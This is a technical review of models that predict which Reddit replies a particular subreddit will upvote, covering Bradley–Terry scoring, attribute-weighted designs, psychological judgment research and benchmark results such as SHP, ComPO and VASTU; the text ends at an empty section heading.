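# Predicting Community-Specific Judgments Through Intermediate Attributes

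## The task of predicting what a community will approve

A preference model is a program that predicts which of two texts people will judge better. Most are built to predict the judgment of people in general, but because groups reward different things, some are built for a single community, a group whose members judge content together. Much of the research uses Reddit, a discussion website with thousands of topic forums called subreddits, where readers vote on one another's comments and anyone can see the resulting scores.

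Suppose someone asks in both r/History and r/AskHistorians why the western Roman Empire fell, and each question gets the same reply: "Too many Goths, not enough money." The reply is short and mildly funny, and it cites nothing. It might do well in r/History but would probably fail in r/AskHistorians. Gilbert, who studied moderation in r/AskHistorians, describes it as a place for academic-level answers, with unusual rules that moderators strictly enforce. *COMPO* (Kumar, Park et al., 2024) uses the same two forums to illustrate how communities with similar questions can have different norms, since r/AskHistorians expects detail and cited sources and r/History has no such rule.

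According to *What Is Reddit?*, an upvote means that a reader likes an item or thinks others should see it, and a downvote means the reverse. An item's net votes are its upvotes minus its downvotes, so twelve upvotes and four downvotes give a score of 8. Researchers use net votes as the sign of a community's approval.

Given a community c, a post x and two replies to it, A and B, the task is to predict which reply the members of c prefer, where the preferred reply is the one with more net votes. Members seldom explain their votes, so a model has to infer the community's taste from the vote outcomes. General quality is a poor stand-in for that taste. Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026) point out in *VASTU* that a comment can be constructive in the abstract and still be redundant in its thread, or be approved in one community and penalised in another. Their version of the task is to predict whether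 a community would value a single comment, with or without the surrounding conversation. In *CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026), the task is to pick the community's favourite from several replies.

### From pairs of replies to a score

The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, comes from chatbot training. It starts with a set of comparisons, each containing a prompt, a chosen text and a rejected text. On Reddit, the post serves as the prompt. Of two comments with different net votes, the higher-voted one is the chosen text and the other is the rejected text.

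Next, developers train a scorer, r, which reads a text and returns one number. They usually take an existing language model and attach a small layer that turns its final internal state into that number. The scorer never sees a correct score, because the data contain none. It sees only which text won. A rule published by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry in 1952 connects the two. It assumes that every item has a hidden positive strength and wins a comparison in proportion to that strength, so that an item with strength p beats one with strength q with probability p/(p + q). If each strength is the exponential of a score, the rule becomes

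P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If A's score is 1 higher than B's, A is e (about 2.72) times as strong as B and wins with probability 2.72/3.72, or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

Training lowers the average of a loss, −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), over all the records. The loss is 0.31 if the scorer places the chosen text one point above the rejected one, and 1.31 if it places it one point below, which leads to a larger correction to the scorer's parameters. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that this procedure amounts to logistic regression on score differences.

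The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would change no prediction, and a single score does not measure an amount of approval. On Reddit, both replies in a pair answer the same post, so the training data also do not determine how scores under one post compare with scores under another.

In the last step, a preference model becomes a reward model when developers use its score to train a language model or select among its outputs. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) covers the main methods. In rejection sampling, a language model writes several candidates and developers use the scores to filter them. In reinforcement learning, training adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely, while a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. Goyal and colleagues list further uses for a community-specific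 scorer, including ranking candidate replies by expected local approval and finding good examples to show a language model.

### What pooling does to opposite tastes

This pipeline doesn't record who made each comparison. Suppose a scholarly forum and a joke forum each compare a sourced essay with a joke 100 times. The essay wins 90 times in the scholarly forum and 10 times in the joke forum. In the pooled data it wins 100 times out of 200, so the best-fitting score difference is zero and the scorer predicts a 50% win rate everywhere, which is wrong by 40 percentage points in both forums. Two scorers trained separately on each forum would have learned differences of about +2.2 and −2.2 and matched each forum's win rate exactly.

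If the scholarly forum instead supplies 300 comparisons at the same rates, the essay wins 280 out of 400, or 70%, and the scorer picks it in both forums. The scorer then underestimates how often the scholarly forum prefers the essay, and in the joke forum it picks the losing text nine times out of ten.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the missing information hidden context, meaning anything that affects the judgments and does not reach the model. They prove that without it, a Bradley–Terry scorer given unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs ranks each text by its average probability of beating the others, known in voting theory as the Borda count. This count does not reflect how much each judge cares. Their example is a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well-off and would rather not read about the Pell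 Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of users lose one unit of usefulness from the information and the other 20% gain twenty, the average user gains 3.2 units, yet 80% of comparisons go against mentioning the grant. Reddit votes also leave out strength of feeling, since each user has one vote per item.

A language model trained on pooled scores has the same problem. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an extreme case in which opposed rewards cancel, leaving no signal to learn from.

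The simplest remedy for the harm of pooling communities is to include the community in the scorer's input. Kumar and colleagues put the subreddit's name in front of the text, so the scorer can reverse its ranking of the same two replies when the name changes. Another option is to train one model per subreddit. *The Language of Approval* (2025) compares such "local" models with a "global" model trained on all subreddits together. Neither remedy requires the model to represent named attributes such as humour or formality, so the harm of pooling does not by itself justify using them.

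### Why communities and not individuals

If pooling communities obscures differences in their tastes, pooling the members of one community should do the same on a smaller scale. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, makes this argument against pooled training in general. If 60% of judges like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats, a model fitted to their combined preferences will favour directness, and the "average user" it serves may match no real person. Members of a subreddit can be divided in this way as easily as a panel of paid annotators.

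Researchers model groups rather than individuals mostly for practical reasons. One person provides few judgments, and a separate model for each person is expensive. Lin and Wei argue that people sort themselves into groups with shared norms, so the sum of many noisy individual reactions gives a steadier signal than any single reaction. Group data also reveal less about each person. Kumar and colleagues, for example, use vote totals and discard the identities of the people who wrote the posts and comments.

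A net vote total conceals disagreement. Lin and Wei give the example of a comment with 10 upvotes and 5 downvotes, which has the same net votes as one with 100 upvotes and 95 downvotes. Two thirds of voters approved of the first comment, while voters on the second were split almost evenly, but Reddit's data interface gives researchers only the difference. Lin and Wei therefore estimate the hidden counts and also have models predict how a community's support divides among several replies. Most work on community preferences predicts only which reply wins. "What r/AskHistorians prefers" is shorthand for the balance of votes there, which also reflects influences other than approval, such as how early a comment appeared.

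### Three ways to build the scorer

An attribute is a nameable property of a text that can influence how people judge it, such as politeness, sarcasm or an appeal to tradition. Communities can give the same attribute different weights. *PrefPalette* (Li, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of humour, which audiences value more in stand-up comedy than in news reporting. If a community's taste consists largely of such weights, it might help a model to measure the attributes first and then learn the weights. Scorers have three designs, which differ in how closely they follow this approach.

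A direct model goes from text to score with no named attributes in between:

r_c(x, y) = f_c(x, y).

Here y is the reply, and f_c is a neural network that either receives the community's name or learns from that community's votes alone.

An attribute-only model computes its score from attribute values and nothing else. In the simplest version it adds them up with one weight per attribute and community:

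r_c(x, y) = w_c1 · a_1(x, y) + … + w_cn · a_n(x, y).

Suppose the essay rates 0.9 for formality and 0.1 for humour, and the joke 0.2 and 0.8. If the scholarly forum's weights are 3 for formality and −1 for humour, the essay scores 2.6 and the joke −0.2, which gives the essay a 94% chance of winning. In the joke forum, with weights of −1 and 2, the essay's chance is 11%. Only the weights differ between the forums. According to *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), Springall treated the strengths in the Bradley–Terry model as weighted sums of features as early as 1973. In machine learning, this design is called a concept bottleneck model (*Concept Bottleneck Models*, 2020). *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) applies it to chatbots, rating text on concepts such as helpfulness and correctness and computing a score from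 those ratings.

An attribute-assisted model reads the text and also receives representations of its attributes:

r_c(x, y) = f_c(x, y, a_1, …, a_n).

PrefPalette, the system of Li and colleagues, belongs to this type.

The attribute-only design risks losing the most accuracy. It can use only the attributes on its list, so it cannot account for factual correctness or a forum's running jokes if the list omits them. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, regard a complete list as often infeasible. Even a complete list may not be enough for a weighted sum, because attributes can interact. A forum might enjoy sarcasm in a one-line reply and resent it in a long one, and no single weight for sarcasm can express that. The direct model doesn't have these limits, but it must learn from votes alone that sarcasm exists and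 matters. An attribute-assisted model could avoid that work, but a program computes the attributes from the same text that the model already reads, so they add no new facts about the reply. They can only make the pattern easier to learn from a limited number of votes, so any advantage should shrink as votes accumulate.

The designs rank differently on how easily they can be inspected. A weighted sum over named attributes shows exactly how each one moved the score, provided that the program measuring "formality" does measure formality. If a neural network combines the attributes, their values remain readable, but how they produced the score does not. A direct model shows neither. The attribute-assisted design is harder to rank because it lists attributes and may attach weights to them, but also has a second route straight from the text to the score. Debot and Marra call such a route a sidechannel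 and observe that, at the extreme, a model could rely on it completely and bypass the named concepts. To test for this reliance, they propose replacing the sidechannel's content with something unrelated to the input and counting how often the prediction stays the same. Without such a test, a large weight on humour does not establish that humour drove the prediction.

The third consideration is adaptation to a new group. Once the attributes are measured, an attribute-only model needs just one new weight per attribute. Two methods adapt to individual users in the same way. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) describes a large shared set of parameters that computes a text's features, plus a short list of weights for each person. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) fits a new user's weights by logistic regression, which is stable once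 the features are known. Both methods learn unnamed features from data, so quick adaptation does not depend on human-readable attributes. Direct models can also adapt. According to *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026), Group Preference Optimization trains one predictor across several groups, then predicts an unseen group's preferences from a few of its examples. An attribute-assisted model can reuse its attribute measures for every community but still has to learn how those measures and the text together predict the new community's judgments.

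### The Schwartz values

Any design with attributes needs a list of them. Style supplies some obvious candidates, such as formality and length. For deeper motives, several researchers turn to the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory treats values as the criteria by which people evaluate actions, people and events. Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, identifies ten that people in all cultures recognise:

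- self-direction (independent thought and action) and stimulation (novelty and excitement)
- hedonism (pleasure), achievement (success by social standards) and power (status and control)
- security (safety and stability), conformity (restraint and obedience to norms) and tradition (respect for custom)
- benevolence (the welfare of people close to oneself) and universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature)

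Schwartz's theory arranges ten values in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones across from each other. Schwartz (2022) gives two examples of conflict, power with universalism and tradition with hedonism. If replies that appeal to tradition tend to score low on hedonism, the two measurements carry overlapping information, and a preference model may not be able to tell from votes alone which value the community responded to. The theory also describes what motivates people, whereas a model needs to detect a value in a comment of perhaps twenty words. *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012) reports that individuals differ substantially in their priorities while most societal groups have similar averages, which is a caution for group modelling. Subreddits may diverge more than whole societies do, since people choose which ones to join.

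### Preference accuracy and AUC

Because raw scores have no fixed meaning, researchers judge a model by how well it predicts comparisons it did not see in training. Preference accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the model picks the text that people preferred, and random guessing gives 50%. Accuracy depends on the test pairs as well as the model, since pairs with a wide gap in votes are usually easier to predict than near-ties.

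When the task is to judge single comments, researchers label each one approved or unapproved and often report the AUC ("area under the curve"). This is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen approved comment above a randomly chosen unapproved one, and random guessing gives 0.5. For example, if three approved comments score 2.0, 1.1 and 0.3, and two unapproved ones score 0.7 and −0.5, the approved comment scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The AUC doesn't require a cut-off between "approve" and "disapprove", and it remains usable when approved comments are rare.

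An AUC of 0.75 and a preference accuracy of 75% measure different things. Preference accuracy, as defined for this task, compares two replies to the same post. The AUC usually pools comments from many posts, so a model can raise it by detecting which discussions attract votes, even if it can't predict which reply in a given discussion the members would favour.

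## Psychological studies that split judgments into cues

Researchers used weighted sums of attributes to describe human judgment long before preference models used them. In 1923, Henry Wallace proposed using them to analyse "what is on the corn judge's mind" when the judge grades ears of corn. Psychologists began using the method in the 1950s.

The underlying idea, multi-attribute decision making, has the same form as an attribute-only model. A person with weights w_i prefers the option whose attribute values x_i give the highest total:

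U = w_1x_1 + … + w_nx_n = Σ w_i x_i.

Suppose Anna and Ben are comparing three flats and agree on each flat's ratings, from 0 to 10, for cheapness, space and a short commute. Anna weights these attributes 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and Ben weights them 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6.

| Flat | Cheapness | Space | Short commute | Anna's total | Ben's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4 | 3 | 6.8 | 3.9 |
| B | 5 | 8 | 5 | 5.6 | 5.9 |
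| C | 3 | 5 | 9 | 4.6 | 7.2 |

Anna ranks the flats A, B, C and Ben ranks them C, B, A, although they agree on every fact about the flats. The formula also sets how much of one attribute makes up for a loss in another. For Anna, one extra point of cheapness makes up for losing three points of space, however cramped the flat already is. The meaning of a weight depends on its attribute's scale, so researchers usually standardise the attributes first, giving each a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

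### Recovering the weights from many judgments

People's own reports of their weights are only partly accurate, so psychologists estimate the weights from judgments. They use Egon Brunswik's lens model, which his student Kenneth Hammond applied to clinical judgment (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018, *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*). A judge usually cannot observe the thing to be judged and has to infer it from observable attributes, called cues. In one example from *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013), physicians rated the severity of Hodgkin's disease from biopsy slides. The cues were features of the slides, and the criterion, or true outcome, was how many months each patient survived.

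Policy capturing deals with the judge's side of the lens. A researcher describes many cases by the same set of cues, asks a judge to rate each case, and finds the weighted sum of the cues that best fits the ratings, usually by linear regression. The fitted equation is called the "model of the judge". Its multiple correlation, R, is the correlation between its predictions and the judge's ratings, with 1 meaning a perfect fit.

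Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, reports on two judges who rated the intelligence of 100 people from profiles of nine scores. Weighted sums of the scores correlated 0.948 and 0.829 with the judges' ratings. When the judges rated the same profiles again several days later, their new ratings correlated 0.876 and 0.836 with their earlier ones. No equation can predict the part of a rating that changes from one day to the next. After Hoffman corrected for this inconsistency, the first judge's correlation rose to slightly above 1, so the weighted sum captured practically all the stable variation in those ratings. The second judge's rose to 0.907, which left 17.7% of the stable variation unexplained.

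### Models that outperform the judges they imitate

Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, tested whether such an equation could diagnose patients better than the clinician it imitated. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had each rated 861 psychiatric patients as more or less likely to be psychotic rather than neurotic, using only each patient's 11 scores on a personality questionnaire, the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI). Goldberg fitted one equation to each psychologist's ratings without using the actual diagnoses, then compared the ratings and the equation's predictions with those diagnoses. The average correlation with the diagnoses was 0.28 for the psychologists and 0.31 for the equations. The equation was more accurate than the psychologist it imitated for 25 of the 29 psychologists (86%). When Goldberg fitted the equations to a tenth of the patients and tested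 them on the rest, they were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons.

The lens model equation explains how a copy can be more accurate than the original:

r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1 − R_e²)·√(1 − R_s²).

Here r_a is the correlation between judgment and truth. R_e measures how well a weighted sum of the cues can predict the truth, and R_s measures how well another weighted sum of them can predict the judge's judgments. G is the correlation between the two sums' predictions, so it measures how appropriately the judge weights the cues. C is the correlation between the two sums' errors, and it is above zero if the judge has valid knowledge that a weighted sum misses.

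Goldberg's averages were G = 0.68, R_e = 0.46, R_s = 0.77 and C = 0.08. These make the first term about 0.24 and the second about 0.05, and their sum is close to the observed 0.28. An equation applies its weights with perfect consistency, so R_s becomes 1, the first term rises to 0.31 and the second disappears. In this task, the gain from consistency (about 0.07) was slightly larger than the loss of knowledge that the equation didn't capture (about 0.05).

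Later studies mostly agree. In *Determinants of linear judgment*, Karelaia and Hogarth (2007) pooled 259 task environments from 78 papers. Judges' ratings correlated 0.55 with the truth on average, compared with an estimated 0.64 for models of the judges. The journal version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers 249 environments from 86 papers and also reports that human judges were fairly accurate on average. In *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016) excluded studies that let judges learn from feedback. The models beat the judges in 42 of 52 tasks, but their average gain was smaller, at 0.07. The gain was 0.03 over experts and 0.12 over novices, though Kaufmann and Wittmann do not consider this clear evidence that expertise matters.

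The advantage over the judge has no direct counterpart in predicting votes. A diagnosis can reveal that a clinician was wrong about a patient, but when the target is a community's approval, the votes are themselves the judgments to predict. R_s, the fit to the judge, is therefore more relevant. It averaged 0.80 in Karelaia and Hogarth's data.

Goldberg's results also support Lin and Wei's argument that a group gives a steadier signal than an individual. R_s was 0.89 for the average of all 29 psychologists' ratings, compared with 0.77 for individual psychologists. Net votes also combine many judgments, but Reddit users choose what to vote on, whereas the psychologists all rated the same profiles.

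### Crude weights work nearly as well

If the equations succeed because they capture an expert's weights, then arbitrary weights should do worse. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reports a test of this by Dawes and Corrigan. For each of five earlier studies, they generated 10,000 equations with random weights, fixing only each weight's sign so that every cue counted in the sensible direction. They also tried weighting all standardised cues equally. The table shows average correlations with the true outcome. For the last column, the researchers fitted the weights to known outcomes and tested them on new cases.

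| Task | Judges | Models of judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted to outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades, judged at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Student grades, judged at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

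Equal weights did better than the judges' own weights in all five studies, while random weights did better in three and worse in two. The judges' weights therefore added little beyond the direction of each cue. Dawes concludes that experts know what to look for but are poor at combining it. In the Hodgkin's study, for example, the physicians' overall severity ratings had almost no correlation with survival, but the slide features they had coded predicted it when the researcher combined them by regression.

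Equal weights can predict new cases better than fitted weights because fitted weights partly reflect chance patterns in the sample. Dawes says fitted weights become the better choice only when there are 15 to 20 cases per cue, or 150 to 200 cases for ten cues.

### Why a good fit does not reveal the process

Dawes attributes the success of crude weights to a "flat maximum", meaning that large departures from the best weights hardly change the predictions. Suppose two standardised cues, X and Y, are uncorrelated, and one judge uses X + 2Y while another uses 2X + Y. Each judge gives one of the cues twice the weight that the other judge gives it, yet their totals correlate 0.80. If the cues correlate 0.5, the totals correlate 0.93. If the cues are identical, every pair of weights with the same sum gives the same predictions, so no amount of data can distinguish between those pairs.

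The signs of cue weights are easier to infer from judgments than their relative sizes. If cues X and Y are uncorrelated, X + Y and X − Y have a correlation of zero. Judgments can therefore show fairly clearly that one group likes sarcasm and another dislikes it, while leaving it uncertain whether a group cares more about sarcasm or humour.

When cues correlate with each other, regression can also give weight to information that a judge never used. In Hoffman's example, the first cue correlates 0.40 with the judgments, the second correlates zero with them, and the two cues correlate 0.707 with each other. Regression gives the first cue a weight of 0.80 and the second −0.57. The second cue would get that weight even if the judge had never seen it, because subtracting it removes irrelevant variation from the first. Hoffman corrects for this by multiplying each regression weight by the cue's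 correlation with the judgments and dividing by R², which gives relative weights of 1 and 0 here.

Experimenters can avoid much of this trouble by constructing cases with uncorrelated cues. In Karelaia and Hogarth's collection, 62% of the laboratory environments had uncorrelated cues, but none of the field environments did. Comments that people write for one another count as field environments.

A weighted sum can also predict well when the true rule is of a different kind. In the ellipse task in Dawes's table, Yntema and Torgerson set the true value of each ellipse by multiplying its size, eccentricity and greyness in pairs and adding the products, so the effect of each feature depended on the other two. A plain sum of the features with equal weights still correlated 0.97 with the true values. Dawes's condition for such success is that raising a cue always shifts the true value in the same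 direction, whatever the other cues are. Many rules that are not sums meet this condition.

Hoffman called these equations "paramorphic", a term from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite share the chemical formula CaCO₃ but have different crystal structures, so the formula alone does not distinguish them. Similarly, an equation can predict judgments correctly without showing how the judge reached them.

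In one of Hoffman's cases, a psychologist who rated sociability from eight personality scores described a complicated method, in which some scores mattered only in pairs and middling values hardly counted. Hoffman presents an equation based on that description, which multiplies scores together and gives extra weight to extreme values. Its results correlated 0.88 with the psychologist's ratings, while a plain weighted sum of the eight scores correlated 0.91. It is hard to tell from these correlations alone whether the psychologist used a simpler method than the one described or the equation translated the description badly.

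Other researchers have found structure in judgments that weighted sums don't capture. *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment* (1995) reanalyses the MMPI ratings that Goldberg used and reports that equations fit better when they include the spread of scores within a patient's profile. A weighted sum can therefore predict judgments accurately even when they depart from it systematically.

### Weights that change with the question

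Later research on choice challenged the assumption that each judge has one fixed set of weights. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) cites Paul Slovic (1995) for the view that people often construct a preference when asked for it. The classic demonstration uses two bets, one with a high chance of a small prize and one with a low chance of a large prize. Many people choose the safer bet but name a higher selling price for the riskier one, and no single set of weights gives both answers. People seem to focus more on the size of the prize when naming a price and more on the chance of winning when choosing.

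Christopher Hsee and colleagues (1999) described a related change in people's judgments when they see options side by side instead of separately. In Hsee's best-known example, one second-hand music dictionary has 10,000 entries and looks new, while another has 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who see only one of them offer more for the new-looking copy, since few people know how many entries a music dictionary ought to have. People who see both offer more for the larger one, because comparison makes the number of entries easier to evaluate and so gives it more weight.

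Readers of a Reddit thread often see several replies together, so the weight they put on detail may depend on how detailed the neighbouring replies are. A scorer that scores each reply separately would miss this effect. A Bradley–Terry scorer, for example, gives a reply the same score whichever reply it is compared with, even if the attribute weights vary with the post and the reply being scored.

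Some rules also prevent a high rating on one attribute from making up for a low rating on another. Suppose a judge accepts a text only if it rates at least 0.5 for both accuracy and civility. A text rated 0.5 on both passes, but a text rated 1 for accuracy and 0.4 for civility fails, as does one with those ratings reversed. A weighted sum ranks the passing text above the first failing text only if the weight on civility is more than five times the weight on accuracy, and above the second only if the weight on accuracy is more than five times the weight on civility. No pair of positive weights meets both conditions.

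The evidence that people judge in this way is less direct than the evidence for changing weights. Ganzach (2000), in *The weighing of pathological and non-pathological information in clinical judgment*, found that the clinicians in the MMPI data gave signs of illness too much weight relative to other information, but this falls short of a veto. Karelaia and Hogarth compared environments by how unequal the true weights were. Where each cue outweighed all the lesser ones together, as with weights of 4, 2 and 1, judges' accuracy averaged 0.51, compared with 0.66 where all cues counted equally. Judges were also less consistent there, with an R_s of 0.74 against 0.82 elsewhere. These figures measure how well people judge in such environments and do not establish which rule they follow.

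A model with context-dependent weights can represent more of this behaviour than a fixed sum can. If it puts all its weight on the lowest-rated attribute, the text rated 0.5 on both attributes scores 0.5 and the other two score 0.4, which reproduces the veto. Li and colleagues use this literature to justify weights that vary with the text. The research broadly supports that choice, since the same person can weight the same attributes differently in different settings. However, it does not show which attributes to include. Most of the experiments also changed only the question or the set of options, while a model of many subreddits must account for differences between people as well.

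Flexible weights are also harder to identify than fixed ones. One set of fixed weights must fit all of a judge's ratings, although several sets can still fit when cues are correlated. If the weights can change with every text, many more combinations fit the same votes. Suppose a formal, serious reply beats an informal, funny one. A model could explain the vote equally well with a large weight on formality in the first reply or a large negative weight on humour in the second. Telling these explanations apart requires a comparison in which formality changes and humour stays the same.

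## Prediction tests of models that go straight from text to votes

Named attributes are worth adding to a preference model only if they help it predict better than a direct model trained on the text and votes alone. Researchers have trained direct models on Reddit votes for several years, and most of these models pick the higher-voted of two replies about two thirds of the time.

### Scorers for Reddit as a whole

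*Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) presents DialogRPT, a set of GPT-2-based models that rank candidate chatbot replies by how people would react to them. A Microsoft Research team developed the models to make chatbot replies less bland, and trained them on 133 million pairs built from Reddit data from 2011 and 2012. One model predicts a comment's net votes, and others predict how many direct replies it will get and how long the conversation after it will run.

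Early comments tend to collect more votes than late ones, and comments in busy forums more than those in quiet ones. To limit both effects, Gao and colleagues compared only replies to the same post or comment, posted within an hour of each other, and required a minimum gap in votes. DialogRPT doesn't receive the subreddit's name, so it learns what Reddit users approve of in general.

On 5,000 pairs from 2013, the net-vote model picked the higher-voted reply 68.3% of the time. A baseline that averaged the typical vote rank of each word in the reply was right 57.1% of the time, and one that used only the reply's length was right 53.1% of the time. A reply's popularity with voters also differed from its ability to start a discussion, since the model trained on the number of direct replies picked the higher-voted reply in only 60.1% of pairs.

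Kawin Ethayarajh, Heidi Zhang, Yizhong Wang and Dan Jurafsky handled timing differently in the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP, 2023). In each pair of comments, they count one as preferred only if it is newer than the other and still has the higher score. The dataset contains 385,000 comparisons from 18 subreddits where people post questions or instructions, on subjects from baking to law.

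Suppose 1,000 people see an early reply and 5% of them upvote it, while 500 people see a later reply and 8% upvote it. The early reply gets more votes, 50 to 40, although readers liked it less. SHP leaves out this pair. If 12% of the later reply's readers had upvoted it, it would have received 60 votes to the early reply's 50 despite its smaller audience, and SHP would include the pair.

A model with 3 billion parameters, trained on all 18 subreddits, was 72–73% accurate overall and 65% to 80% accurate on individual subreddits. The dataset's creators warn that a model trained on one subreddit will do poorly on an unrelated one, for example if it is trained on cooking questions and tested on answers about cars. That could be because the two groups have different tastes or simply because the topics differ.

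Under this rule, the preferred comment in SHP is always the later one, so a model could gain accuracy by recognising signs that a comment was posted later, such as a reference to other people's answers.

### Adding the community's name

Kumar and colleagues adopted the later-but-higher rule and also required the preferred comment to have at least twice as many votes as the other. Their dataset has about 1.37 million training pairs from 187 subreddits, sorted into five groups whose members discuss similar subjects but differ in values or norms. They removed pairs in which one comment had more than five times as many sentences as the other, and kept at most five pairs per thread.

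They then trained two versions of a scorer based on Llama 2 7B, an open language model. Both versions took the post and a reply as input, and one also took the subreddit's name. The table shows each version's preference accuracy on held-out pairs.

| Group | Subreddits | Without the name | With the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 71 | 66.1% | 66.2% |
| Finance | 11 | 65.7% | 66.0% |
| Politics | 63 | 63.4% | 64.2% |
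| History | 5 | 64.1% | 65.2% |
| Gender and sexuality | 37 | 63.3% | 64.5% |

The name helped in every group, but by at most 1.2 percentage points. The history test set comes from only 591 posts, so the gain there could easily be due to chance.

The gains are probably small partly because the post often reveals the community. For example, a question about early retirement suggests what kind of forum it came from. Communities may also agree about most pairs, since a clear answer can beat a rambling one in both conservative and liberal forums. The accuracies do not distinguish between these explanations, but a later experiment supports the first.

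In that experiment, Kumar and colleagues trained language models to write replies. Their method, ComPO, puts the subreddit's name in front of the post and then applies direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred replies more likely relative to rejected ones without training a separate scorer. They asked GPT-4 which of two generated replies would get more upvotes in the subreddit. ComPO beat the same training without subreddit names in all five groups, with win rates from 55.0% for gender to 62.3% for history. It was more likely to win when the subreddit was hard for a classifier to guess from the post, as one would expect if the name is redundant when the post already makes the subreddit clear.

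They also gave the trained model the name of a random subreddit from the same group. Replies written with the random name won only 41.2% of comparisons against replies written with the correct name in politics, and 47.8% in finance. The model had therefore learned something specific to each name. It is less certain how well this matched the real community, because GPT-4, rather than the community's members, judged the replies.

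Kumar and colleagues also recruited human annotators who resembled the members of eight subreddits, 58% of whom used the relevant subreddit at least occasionally. The annotators predicted which of two replies would get more upvotes, or chose a tie. They picked ComPO's reply in 46.5% of cases and the reply from the model without names in 37.1%. ComPO's advantage was largest in r/Conservative, at 50.6% to 27.6%. In history, where the benefit had been largest in GPT-4's evaluation, the human results were mixed.

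Agreement among the annotators was modest, with a Fleiss's κ of 0.36, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They marked 14.2% of ComPO's replies as gibberish, compared with 18.8% of the other model's, so some of ComPO's advantage may come from fluency rather than a better fit to the community.

### Separate models for separate communities

The VASTU benchmark, by Goyal and colleagues, tests judgments of single comments. It has 75,000 comments from 15 subreddits about gaming, science, questions and answers, advice, and politics. Half are labeled HIGH, meaning their net votes are above the 95th percentile for their subreddit. The other half are labeled LOW, defined as below the 70th percentile in the main text and as the bottom 30% in an appendix. Both definitions leave out the comments in between, which makes the two classes easier to tell apart.

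The table gives the AUC for the main types of model. ModernBERT is an encoder, a language model that converts text into numbers for a classifier instead of writing a reply. Gemma-3-4B is a small language model that Goyal and colleagues fine-tuned on the votes, whereas GPT-4o received only instructions.

| Model | Comment alone | With community description and parent comment |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, one model per community | 0.74 | – |
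| ModernBERT, one model for all | 0.73 | – |
| Logistic regression, one model per community | 0.69 | – |
| Logistic regression, one model for all | 0.65 | – |
| Gemma-3-4B, fine-tuned | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| DialogRPT | 0.59 | – |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 0.58 | 0.62 |

Training on votes clearly helped, as even logistic regression did better than the best prompted result, 0.62. Training a separate model for each community helped much less, adding 0.01 for ModernBERT. As with the subreddit names in ComPO, a capable model seems to learn most of what it can use from pooled data.

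The ModernBERT classifier also received measurements of features such as politeness, sentiment and toxicity, so it is not a purely direct model here. Goyal and colleagues tested the value of these features only in simpler classifiers, where the most useful group raised the AUC by 0.01. The fine-tuned Gemma model did not receive these features and performed nearly as well as ModernBERT when its input included the parent comment.

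With plain prompts, the language models labelled more than 80% of HIGH comments as LOW. Goyal and colleagues examined 150 of GPT-4o's mistakes and found that it often rejected short, witty or profane comments, as well as in-jokes in gaming forums. It also overrated comments that merely sounded authoritative in subreddits like r/AskHistorians.

The prompt probably contributed to the false negatives. Its question is whether a comment would be in the top 5% by upvotes, but half of the comments in the test are. A literal reading of the question favors answering LOW nearly every time.

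Asking for step-by-step reasoning, or listing the ten Schwartz values in the prompt, led the models to label more comments HIGH and reduced the false-negative rate by nearly 30 percentage points. However, the models did not become much better at identifying which comments were HIGH. The reasoning prompt lowered GPT-4o's AUC from 0.58 to 0.56 and raised the AUC of GPT-5-mini, a model built for reasoning, from 0.53 to 0.55.

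The form of the answers may account for part of the gap between prompted models and encoders. An encoder outputs a probability for each comment, which ranks all the comments, while the prompted models output only HIGH or LOW, which leaves many ties. If a model outputs HIGH for 18% of HIGH comments and 2% of LOW ones, its AUC is 0.58 when ties count as half. It might have ranked the comments better if it could have output a degree of confidence.

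### Newer comments and other language models

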